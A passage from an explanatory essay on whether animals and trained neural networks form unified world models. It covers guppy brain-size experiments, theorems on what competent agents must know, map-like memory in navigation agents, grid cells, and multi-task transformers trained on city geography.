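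Large-brained females may have survived because they assessed the danger better, but breeding for brain size also changed other traits. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* reports that large- and small-brained guppies differed in personality. A fish that responds differently to stress or new places might avoid a predator more often without understanding it any better.

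The evidence that larger brains improved learning is also mixed. Large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test, but Healy and Rowe questioned whether this showed that larger brains cause better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the causal conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later test of 96 females on a reversal task, in which the experimenters repeatedly switched which choice brought food. Brain size did not predict the learning strategies the fish used.

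Predators may select for brain size in some conditions and not in others. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, call the existing evidence inconclusive, partly because predators may have different effects at different ages and because places with many predators also differ in other ways. They exposed adult guppies to predators, compared the survivors' brains, and found that predation changed how brain size varied with body size in females.

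The guppy experiments are fair evidence that something associated with a larger brain can help a fish survive predators, but they don't show that it was a world model. Sharper eyes, faster reactions or greater caution could each have produced this result.

### Why brain size is a poor measure of a shared model

Even if predators or companions did favour larger brains, a larger brain would not necessarily contain a shared model. One animal's brain might grow by a fifth because it has more neurons for processing fine visual detail, while the animal still keeps separate rules for feeding and fleeing. Another animal might gain a few connections that let its fleeing circuits use the map it uses to find food. Its brain would hardly grow, but it could now use what it learned while feeding to escape.

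A brain with a unified model need not be larger, and sharing one map among several behaviours could even make it smaller. In an invented example, if six behaviours each have their own map of a million neurons, the total is six million. One shared map of a million neurons, with 200,000 more to connect it to each behaviour, takes up 2.2 million.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object more broadly to relying on brain size and neuron counts. They argue that much of the variation in brain size between species reflects the demands of sensing and moving. In primates, for example, the growth of brain areas usually considered "non-visual" closely follows the growth of the visual system. Brain regions also evolve together as networks. The cerebellum expanded quickly relative to the neocortex in several ape lineages, so explaining apes' abilities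 by the neocortex alone would be misleading.

Barton and Barrett therefore reject the idea that species can be ranked on a general scale of intelligence. They think an animal's body and ancestry shape what it can learn and how. They cite an experiment in which three species of monkey watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and the monkeys' ability to predict the outcomes depended on whether they had opposable thumbs. In another test, babies who usually searched for an object in the wrong place could succeed when experimenters put weights on their arms or stood them up. If success depended only on a stored idea of where the object was, neither change should have mattered.

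Octopuses are the main example of how far lineages can differ. They have large nervous systems and behave flexibly, but most live alone and die young. Brain size in octopuses and their relatives doesn't correlate with social life, so social pressure can't be a general requirement for large brains. The motor areas of the octopus brain lack the map of the body found in mammals. If an octopus and a rat both find a way around a barrier, they may be using quite different mechanisms.

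Triki and colleagues agree that much of the variation in brain size comes from sensory and motor systems, but propose that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition once those systems are set aside. Barton and Barrett reply that cognition can't be separated from those systems, because animals learn about the world by sensing it and moving through it.

Barton and Barrett are also sceptical of using internal models to explain behaviour at all. They say researchers usually infer a complex model from complex behaviour, but simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour too. This is a serious problem for interpreting the mice's baiting and peeking, but less of one for the one-changed-fact test, which doesn't depend on how complex a behaviour looks.

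## What carries over from natural selection to training

Biologists have to infer from living animals which pressures acted on their ancestors, whereas engineers choose the pressures on an artificial network and can retrain it under different ones. Researchers can therefore use networks to test ideas about how brains and world models evolved, but only ideas about pressures that training shares with natural selection.

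### Genomes and weights

Natural selection changes the genome, which holds instructions for growing a nervous system. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a single mutation may alter thousands of connections at once. Selection could gather scattered neurons into a ganglion this way. Training adjusts each weight in an artificial network separately, but it usually leaves the layout as the engineers designed it. Ordinary training can't add a layer or move a unit, so the engineers mostly decide whether the network is anatomically centralized.

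Natural selection acts on the number of offspring an animal leaves, a single total that reflects all the feeding, fleeing and courting it did in its life. Training calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so it can make small improvements much faster, but only in what the score measures. An engineer who wants an agent to both feed and flee has to include both in its training environment, whereas an animal's life already combines many behaviours.

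An animal's genome stays the same while its neural connections change throughout its life. Training plays the role of both evolution and lifetime learning, because it starts from random weights and ends with a network that has stored particular facts. Engineers then usually freeze the weights. A network with frozen weights can pass the one-changed-fact test only by holding the new fact in its activity, whereas an animal can also store it in its synapses.

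### Which pressures have a counterpart

| Pressure on animals | Counterpart in ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Coordinating a moving body | Only when the network controls a robot or a simulated body |
| Discounting self-caused input | When the agent's actions move its camera, but not when a network learns from recorded text or images |
| Finding the way | In simulated mazes and landscapes, especially if goals, starting points or routes change |
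| Predators, rivals and companions | When the environment contains other agents that respond |
| Economy of wiring | Hardly any |
| Signal delay | Usually none, because the simulation waits for the network's next action |
| Damage | Only when engineers switch off random units during training, a technique called dropout |

Signal delay favors local control in a physical robot if its network is slow compared with the events around it, but it doesn't favor local arm control in a simulated octopus if the simulation pauses while the network computes. Dropout works against hubs, because a network that depends on one unit fails whenever dropout turns that unit off.

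### If brains evolved to save wiring

A layer of 1,000 units that connects fully to another layer of 1,000 has a million weights. On ordinary hardware, it uses about as much computation when most of those weights are near zero as when all of them are useful. The engineers pay for the electricity, but the training score doesn't normally include that cost.

The nearest thing to a charge for connections is weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty to the error:

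total = error + λ Σ w²

where w is the strength of each connection and λ sets the size of the penalty. One connection of strength 1 adds 1 to the sum. Ten connections of strength 0.1 can carry the same signal between them, but they add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours many weak connections over one strong one, which is the opposite of saving wire. Weights also have no length, so long connections cost no more than short ones.

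Barron and colleagues suggest that centralization evolved in animals because it saves wiring. If so, there is no reason to expect ordinary training to gather a network's processing into a hub, because ordinary training does not penalize connections. Whether a network trained this way has a hub is therefore not evidence for or against their argument. To test it, researchers would have to add a penalty for connections, as some experiments with evolved networks do.

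A shared world model might need less storage as well as less wiring, but saving storage is no advantage to a network that has room for six separate maps. Training can still reward sharing because a shared model needs less experience. Suppose an agent must try a gap 300 times to learn how often it can get through, and each of six behaviours takes it there 100 times. Six separate maps would each have data from only 100 attempts, which is too few, while a shared map would have data from 600. Training could therefore favour a shared model for a reason unrelated to wiring, though this argument doesn't show that it will.

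Mathematicians have also studied world models by asking what any competent agent must contain. Their results apply whether natural selection or training produced the agent.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that controlling a system well requires modelling it. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat that holds a room at one temperature while the weather changes.

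The theorem measures success by entropy, so the best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. Suppose a heater brings a room to 20 degrees when set to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in hot weather. A regulator that always picks the right setting makes the temperature perfectly predictable. If two settings worked equally well in mild weather, a regulator that chose between them at random would succeed just as often, but Conant and Ashby exclude it as needlessly complex. The remaining regulators always respond to a given condition in the same way, and Conant and Ashby count that set of responses as a model.

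A list of responses is not a world model, because it can't be used to predict anything, such as what would happen if this thermostat's heater were off on a cold day. The list can even be one response repeated. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees in all weather, the best regulator leaves the heater off all year, and "off, off, off" would count as a model of the weather. The AI researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, wrote that the paper "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen".

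Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but an outside observer supplies the model. For a thermostat, the observer first decides which conditions count as good, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and then finds a set of good joint states of thermostat and room that the system never leaves.

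Within that set, the observer can treat each state of the thermostat as a belief about the room. If the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, "on" can stand for the belief that the room is somewhere in that range. Virgo and colleagues show that such beliefs update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, such as "the room is somewhere between 19 and 25 degrees", and another observer could assign different ones. Their theorem describes how an observer may interpret an agent, so it can't establish what is inside the agent.

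### Agents that adapt to many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can make good decisions, without retraining, after any of a large enough set of changes to its surroundings. A causal model records which things influence which others, so the agent can use it to predict what will happen if someone interferes with one of them.

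Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't make random decisions to see what happens. To sort patients well after any such move, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The proof recovers this knowledge by finding where the agent's best decision changes. In an invented example, a doctor gains 3 points for flagging an infected patient and loses 1 for flagging a healthy one, and nobody can see who is infected. If a share p of patients is infected, flagging everyone earns an average of 3p − (1 − p) points per patient, which is positive only when p is above 0.25. An observer then tells the doctor that a treatment has cured a random share q of the infections. If the doctor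 stops flagging once q reaches 0.5, then (1 − 0.5)p = 0.25, so the original infection rate was 0.5.

The doctor's choices can also show whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection. Suppose the observer says instead that a drug has suppressed every patient's fever, and the doctor keeps flagging patients. This makes sense if infection causes fever. If fever caused infection, the drug would have removed the infections too, and flagging patients would lose points.

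Richens and Everitt show that the recovered model is exact when the agent always decides optimally. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak influences may be impossible to detect. But the theorem applies only to agents that decide well after any change to any relevant variable, and after random mixtures of such changes. No animal or network does this in a complex environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that part of a model could still be recovered from agents that are robust to fewer changes.

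The theorem also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, so it applies to sorting patients but not to walking through a gap. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof. According to the title of a follow-up cited in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the agent's actions affect the outcome through the environment.

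These results concern changes like a stone in the gap, though the agent in the 2024 theorem has only one task. A forager that adapted its feeding to every possible change would need a causal model of everything that affects feeding, but it could still flee by habit.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. They also let its actions change the state of the environment. Their theorem has four assumptions about that environment:

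- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can always see which state it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probabilities never change.

A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

Goals consist of sub-goals that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has two sub-goals, so its depth is 2. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by a fixed sequence of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot must judge which option is more likely to work.

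The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Suppose that jumping from the floor to a ledge works 70 per cent of the time, and a researcher wants to recover this number by watching an agent's choices. The researcher has the agent attempt ten jumps, returning to the floor after each. The agent meets its goal if it turns left at the start and then lands on the ledge at most k times, or if it turns right and lands more than k times. Its first turn commits it to one alternative, so a competent agent has to choose the more likely one.

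| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. A less competent agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole set of probabilities. The researcher can do this by observing the agent's choices, without seeing its weights.

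### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error for each probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability and n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent is competent. A goal with 100 jumps has a depth of 201, because each jump adds two sub-goals and the first turn adds one. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √[0.42 / (200 × 0.8)], or about 0.05. The researcher can therefore place the true value between roughly 0.65 and 0.75.

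Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) at goals with 1,000 jumps would also have to reveal the probability to within about 0.05.

Rare events are different because the error can exceed the true probability. If the ledge gave way on one landing in 1,000, the error at depth 201 and δ = 0.2 could be about 0.0035, more than three times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the competence standard without knowing how rare the event is, even if the event would kill it.

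Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. For goals with a depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average.

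These agents had a built-in world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test whether model-free training produces one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices are consistent with any transition probabilities.

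An agent that wants to be on the ledge after one action only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. It will choose jumping over climbing whether the success rates are 90 and 60 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

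World models become necessary when an agent has to weigh up sequences of actions, rather than respond immediately. Animal reflexes are consistent with this. A fly that extends its legs when a surface looms needs a reliable response, but it doesn't need to estimate what other movements would do. The same distinction explains the weakness of the good regulator theorem, which concerns immediate responses.

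Richens and colleagues conclude from this that animals would need world models if they had to succeed at simple navigation tasks the first time because failure could kill them. The tasks involve one animal on its own, so this would hold without special pressure from social life or uncertain food. This weakens the claim that only group living could have favoured world models. But the proof relies on goals that no animal faces, such as choosing between landing on a ledge at most seven times and landing on it more than seven times. Other sets of goals may also require world models, but biologists would have to show that real animals faced one of those sets.

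The agents in the two theorems also need different amounts of knowledge. Suppose birds always fall silent just as a shadow appears. An agent pursuing goals in this unchanging environment needs to predict that the two occur together. An agent that must cope when someone silences the birds also needs to know whether the silence causes the shadow. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

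### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see everything relevant, which rules out most animals and many trained networks. Two papers from 2026 relax both assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. The guarantee is weaker, though, with the maximum error in the 100-jump example rising from about 0.05 to 0.08. The method also requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent allowed to do half as well as the best could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing.

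Cifuentes also proves that the result still holds when the agent can't tell which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is less impressive because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the floor below the ledge and jump, as often as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it commits to few landings or many.

Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on defining goals by the true state, so that an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an agent that couldn't tell any place from another would not need to know the transition probabilities. An animal fleeing a predator has both a deadline and a limited view, so this extension is weak evidence about what the animal must know.

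*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe. The agent has a history of observations and actions. It is given a plan, such as "go to the gap and push through", and bets on whether it will end up on the other side. It has to perform well on average, but it may fail badly at some bets.

If the chance of getting through is 80 per cent, an agent that bets wrongly a fraction w of the time wins with probability 0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w. Relative to the best possible result, its shortfall is 0.75w. If the shortfall is at most 3 per cent, the agent bets wrongly at most 4 per cent of the time. An agent with good average results must therefore predict correctly in most cases that aren't close to a coin toss.

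Nayebi then proves that such an agent needs memory. A forager at the seed patch may have found the gap blocked that morning, or it may have found it open. The view from the seeds is identical in both cases, but the right bets about the gap are opposite. If the forager's memory were in the same state in both cases, it would have to bet the same way and would lose in one of them.

Simple bets don't recover the probabilities themselves, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the probability is 70 or 90 per cent. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. With ten different lotteries and an average shortfall of 1 per cent, the typical error in a recovered probability is at most 0.15.

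### Does a recovered model have to be one model?

None of these results shows that an agent stores its world model in one place or uses the same model across its behaviours. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a model is encoded in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers call such a model implicit, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to language models.

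The proof requires little sharing between an agent's circuits, as a hypothetical example shows. The test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, many of them zero. Suppose an agent stores each probability in its own circuit, with no connections between circuits. When the agent receives one of the goals from the proof, the relevant circuit chooses the first move. The agent then wanders at random until it reaches the right state, takes the required action and starts wandering again.

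With no deadline, this agent is as competent at those goals as any other. A researcher could recover an accurate model from its choices, but the researcher, not the agent, would have put the 2,000 numbers together.

The agent would do badly at other goals, such as taking a particular route without a detour. An agent that could handle every goal up to a given depth would be harder to build from separate parts. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent could not have a circuit for each and would have to reuse something. This argument from limited storage does not establish whether the agent would reuse one model everywhere or different models in different situations.

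The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that the environment never changes, so it does not cover the case of the stone in the gap. A forager with two accurate maps, one for feeding and one for fleeing, could satisfy the theorem and still fail the one-changed-fact test.

Probing an agent's internals could settle whether it has one map or two, which watching its choices in a fixed environment can't do. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probes may also detect knowledge an agent fails to use. An agent with a good map but a poor planner would make poor choices, so a model recovered from those choices might be worse than the map.

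Nayebi's results on memory come closer to a unified model because they allow the agent's knowledge to depend on what it has just discovered. In one result, tasks fall into separate groups, such as feeding and fleeing, and an agent must remember the distinctions each group requires to do well at both. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". The result constrains which facts the agent remembers but not where it stores them, so one shared memory would satisfy it, and so would two memories that both recorded the relevant facts.

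Either arrangement would pass the one-changed-fact test, but only if the tasks required it. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An agent trained to feed and flee in a maze with fixed walls would not need to use in one task what it discovered in the other. If the walls moved between tasks and the agent could discover this only while feeding, it would have to use that discovery to flee well.

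## Networks trained to navigate or to do many tasks

These theorems describe what a competent agent must know, but not what training produces in practice. To find out, researchers have trained networks without a mapping component and then looked for a map inside them. Some of these networks had to find their way through buildings or mazes, while others only answered questions about places.

### Finding the way without sight

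In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The buildings were simulated copies of real ones, mostly houses. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the target.

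The agents could not see, hear or feel anything. They received little more than the target's location and their own position and heading relative to the start. The simulator supplied the position without error, so the agents didn't need path integration. An agent could detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position hadn't changed as it should. A probe of an agent's memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the agent's last move had caused a collision.

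Each agent was a recurrent network that used its circulating activity as memory. In 18 new buildings, the agents reached the target in about 95 per cent of trials, mostly by following walls. Their average path efficiency was 62.9 per cent, where 100 per cent means always taking the shortest route and a failed trial counts as zero. A simple rule of heading for the target and following any wall in the way scored 46 per cent, even when the team supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

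The team then limited how many past steps an agent could use. With only one step, agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. These agents had trained with unlimited memory, so the sudden limit may have exaggerated how much memory they needed. Agents trained with short memories did better at each length, but even those with 256 steps, the longest memory the team could train, did not match agents with unlimited memory.

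### A second agent with the first one's memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's long memory was a map or a list of past moves. They let one agent reach its target, copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point, and sent the second agent to the same target. The second agent had the same design and had practised using such memories in other buildings. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent.

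The memory accounts for only part of this gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than those with a trained agent's memory. The remaining 9 or so of the 22 points come from other causes, such as excluding trials in which the first agent had failed.

The second agents improved mainly by skipping the first agent's looping detours. They also crossed some floor that the first agent had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. Because this distance is small, the evidence that the second agents inferred that untouched floor was open is weaker than the evidence that they skipped detours.

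The memory was just as useful for the return trip, from the target to the start. In a harder version, the second agent also lost its position signal, leaving it only the copied memory and a record of its own actions. It still often completed trips of up to 5 metres. To do this, it had to keep track of where each action would take it and allow for walls, which brings its memory closer to a world model.

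### Decoded maps and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. If the drawn and true plans each marked 100 squares as open floor, and 49 of those squares were the same, then 151 squares would be open on at least one plan, and the score would be 49/151, or about 32.5 per cent.

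The maps were therefore rough, and not all of their content came from the agent. When an agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor, because it had learned what buildings are usually like.

Another decoder was used to recover an agent's positions from up to 256 steps earlier. It made larger errors for places the agent had visited on a detour. For example, if an agent entered a bathroom, found no way through and returned to the hall, its memory would preserve the hall better than the bathroom. This partly explains the second agents' shortcuts, since the memory they received had already lost much of the information about the detour. The shortcuts are therefore weaker evidence that the agents compared possible routes.

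The forgotten detours also show that the map depended on the task. Each agent had one target per trip, and training never rewarded it for remembering a dead end. But an animal looking for food might later need that dead end as a refuge. A map that keeps only what helps with the current task can't serve several behaviours the way a unified world model does.

### Agents that can see

The evidence for maps is weaker in agents with sight. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces. The trained agent's memory did slightly worse than an untrained agent's on the overlap score (40.1 per cent against 42.9), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked squares (61.8 per cent against 53.1).

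The team suggests that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can look for a doorway instead of remembering where the doorway is. But the sighted agent also used a different network and trained in different buildings, so sight may not explain the whole difference.

Other studies have found partial maps. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents that navigated by sight and found that their networks held information about which places they could reach, whether the target was visible and how far they had progressed from the start. Switching off certain single neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour. This information helps an agent choose its next move, but an agent could have it without representing the layout of the whole building.

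Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed 262 trips by a real robot whose network had learned to turn sensor readings directly into movements. They found that the network could forecast the robot's motion and that its memory held parts of the scene's structure and plans for a limited distance ahead. Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* calls the contents of this memory "elements of emerging maps". By contrast, *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies efficient mapping as a particular difficulty for robots trained this way.

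Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, let their agents see only three by three squares of a ten-by-ten maze at a time. The agents reached the goal in 96 per cent of new mazes. After each success, an agent returned to the start with its memory intact, and its later routes were shorter. When Jin and Jia disturbed the network activity most closely related to the shape of the agents' routes, the agents succeeded half as often and their routes became twice as long.

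This shows that the agents used that activity. But Jin and Jia selected the activity because it matched the agents' paths, not the positions of the walls, so it might represent the route an agent chose without the layout around it.

### Grid cells in artificial networks

Some researchers have looked for signs of the mammalian map in trained networks, especially the hexagonal patterns of grid cells. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported that units resembling grid cells had formed in one such network. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the network was trained directly on path integration, and that a navigating agent then used the result. The finding therefore doesn't show that grid-like units form when a network is rewarded only for reaching goals.

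*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Critics said that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Other networks produced clearer hexagonal patterns, but in 2022 Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that these results depended on finely tuned design choices.

The most important choice was what the network had to output. In many of these studies, it had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip:

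activity = narrow bump − wider, lower bump

Because of the dip, activity rises and falls over a characteristic distance, so units that repeat at that spacing reproduce it efficiently. If activity also can't be negative, the repeating pattern becomes hexagonal. A plain bump, which matches real place cells better, has no such characteristic distance, and many of the more realistic simulated place cells produce no grids.

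Sorscher and colleagues defended their networks, and Schaeffer and others replied twice more. Dorrell and Whittington don't consider fine-tuning a fatal problem, because a brain could have the right settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem.

Grid-like units can also form in networks without path integration or memory. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes one such network, which found paths by vision alone. Its grids were hexagonal when training changed the weights slowly and strictly limited each change, and square when the changes were faster and less restricted.

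Despite the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington think the field now largely agrees on when realistic grid cells form. A network has to update its position from its own movements, keep different places distinguishable, and do both with limited activity that is never negative. In their simulations with few neurons, codes that only had to distinguish places developed units with one or several scattered fields. Grids appeared when the code also had to satisfy

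g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) is the network's activity at place x, Δx is a movement, and W(Δx) is a set of weights that must update the activity correctly for that movement from any starting place. Grids allow one rule everywhere because a step north always shifts the pattern in the same way, whereas scattered fields would need a different rule in each place. With more neurons than places, however, simple place cells were the best code in every case.

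Some networks that have grid cells can still track their position without them, because units that respond in stripes do the path integration. In mice, by contrast, disrupting grid cells impaired path integration. Even a working grid is only a system of coordinates, which can help an animal record that it has gone 3 metres north but not that there is a wall at that spot.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

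The navigation studies mostly gave each agent a single kind of task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, removed movement and varied the number of tasks. The world consisted of 5,075 real cities on a flat map, each identified by a random number. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The network never received any coordinates.

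Park first trained separate networks on each of seven tasks. The way a network's activity arranged the cities depended on the task.

| Task | What the network had to work out | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | A surface |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Perimeter | The length of an outline through several cities | Often a surface |
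| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the shape formed by others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross | None, because the network failed to learn the task |

A probe could read the cities' coordinates from every network except the one that failed. Six networks with very different internal arrangements would have seemed to share the same map if the probe had been the only test.

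To compare the arrangements, Park calculated how similar each network's activity was for every pair of cities. If K and L are the resulting tables for two networks, after centring, their similarity is

⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ are the sizes of the tables. The result is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation, reflection or overall scale. Among the networks that learned a single task, the average similarity for some pairs of tasks was as low as 0.48. When Park trained networks on two tasks each, every average was above 0.84. This held even for networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another trained on compass and perimeter.

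Networks could also learn the crossing task when trained on any other task alongside it. Park suggests that the other task gave them a usable arrangement of the cities. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the directions along which activity varied most contained a recognizable world map, so it was visible without a probe. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a companion paper, reports that all the models contained some map of this kind, but that training on several tasks strengthened it until it dominated their activity.

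Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. Park kept the cities, the network design and the total amount of training the same, but each task came with its own million examples, so a network with two tasks was trained on twice as many different examples as a network with one. Training a single-task network on two million different examples would show whether the variety of examples also contributed.

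Similarity between networks also doesn't show that any one of them is unified. Two networks could each use one map to measure distances and another to find directions, and still resemble each other. To test whether one map serves both purposes, researchers have to change something within a single network.

### Adding Atlantis to the map

Park did this by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. Park took the network trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100,000 examples of one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, mixed with some older examples. Park then tested whether the network could use the new cities in the other six tasks. This is similar to the one-changed-fact test, except that Park added facts instead of changing one, and the network stored them in its weights.

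The network improved substantially on the other tasks when it learned about the new Atlantis cities through the angle task, but when it learned about them through the distance task, it could use them only for distances.

Park then introduced Atlantis through two tasks at once and expected each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two tasks. For example, if angles alone produced 80 per cent of the possible improvement on compass questions, angles and distances together should produce at least 80 per cent. Pairs that included distance consistently fell short.

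When the network's further training had included distances, a probe trained on the original cities had nearly ten times larger errors in locating the new cities, called Atlantis. The plain-language summary of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* places the new cities in a "disconnected corner". They fitted into the map normally when Park included them from the start of training, so their position in the ocean did not cause the problem. A network with about four times as many weights had the same difficulty with distances.

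Park calls distance a "divergent" task because, among networks trained on a single task, the one trained on distance arranges the cities least like the others. These differences in arrangement partly predicted how well knowledge of Atlantis would spread between tasks. But only one of the seven tasks was clearly divergent, the networks were small, and Park doesn't know the mechanism. Still, the experiment shows that a network can use one map for everything it learned together and fail to add new facts to that map.

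### What an optimal classifier must represent

The convergence in Park's networks has a partial theoretical explanation. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, consider an agent that receives repeated noisy readings of a hidden point and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about it. Each question asks which side of a boundary the point is on. They prove that the agent's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point's coordinates, under four assumptions:

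- The agent gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, based on the readings so far.
- The boundaries are straight in the hidden coordinates, though the senses may distort them as long as no two points look identical.
- There are at least as many questions as coordinates, and the boundaries face enough different directions to determine every coordinate.
- The readings contain some noise.

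Suppose the point is a burrow on a plain. One question is whether it lies east of a river, and the other is whether it lies north of a wall that is 2 metres north of the agent. The river runs north to south through the agent's position. For boundaries like these,

coordinate = position of boundary + s × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the agent's probability of "yes", s is the remaining uncertainty in metres, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Let s be 1 metre. If the agent is 84 per cent sure that the burrow is east of the river, its best estimate is 1 metre east. If it is 98 per cent sure that the burrow is north of the wall, its best estimate is 2 + 2 = 4 metres north.

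Without noise, both probabilities would be 100 per cent however far the burrow was beyond the boundaries, so they would not reveal its position. If both boundaries ran north to south, the answers would never reveal how far north the burrow was.

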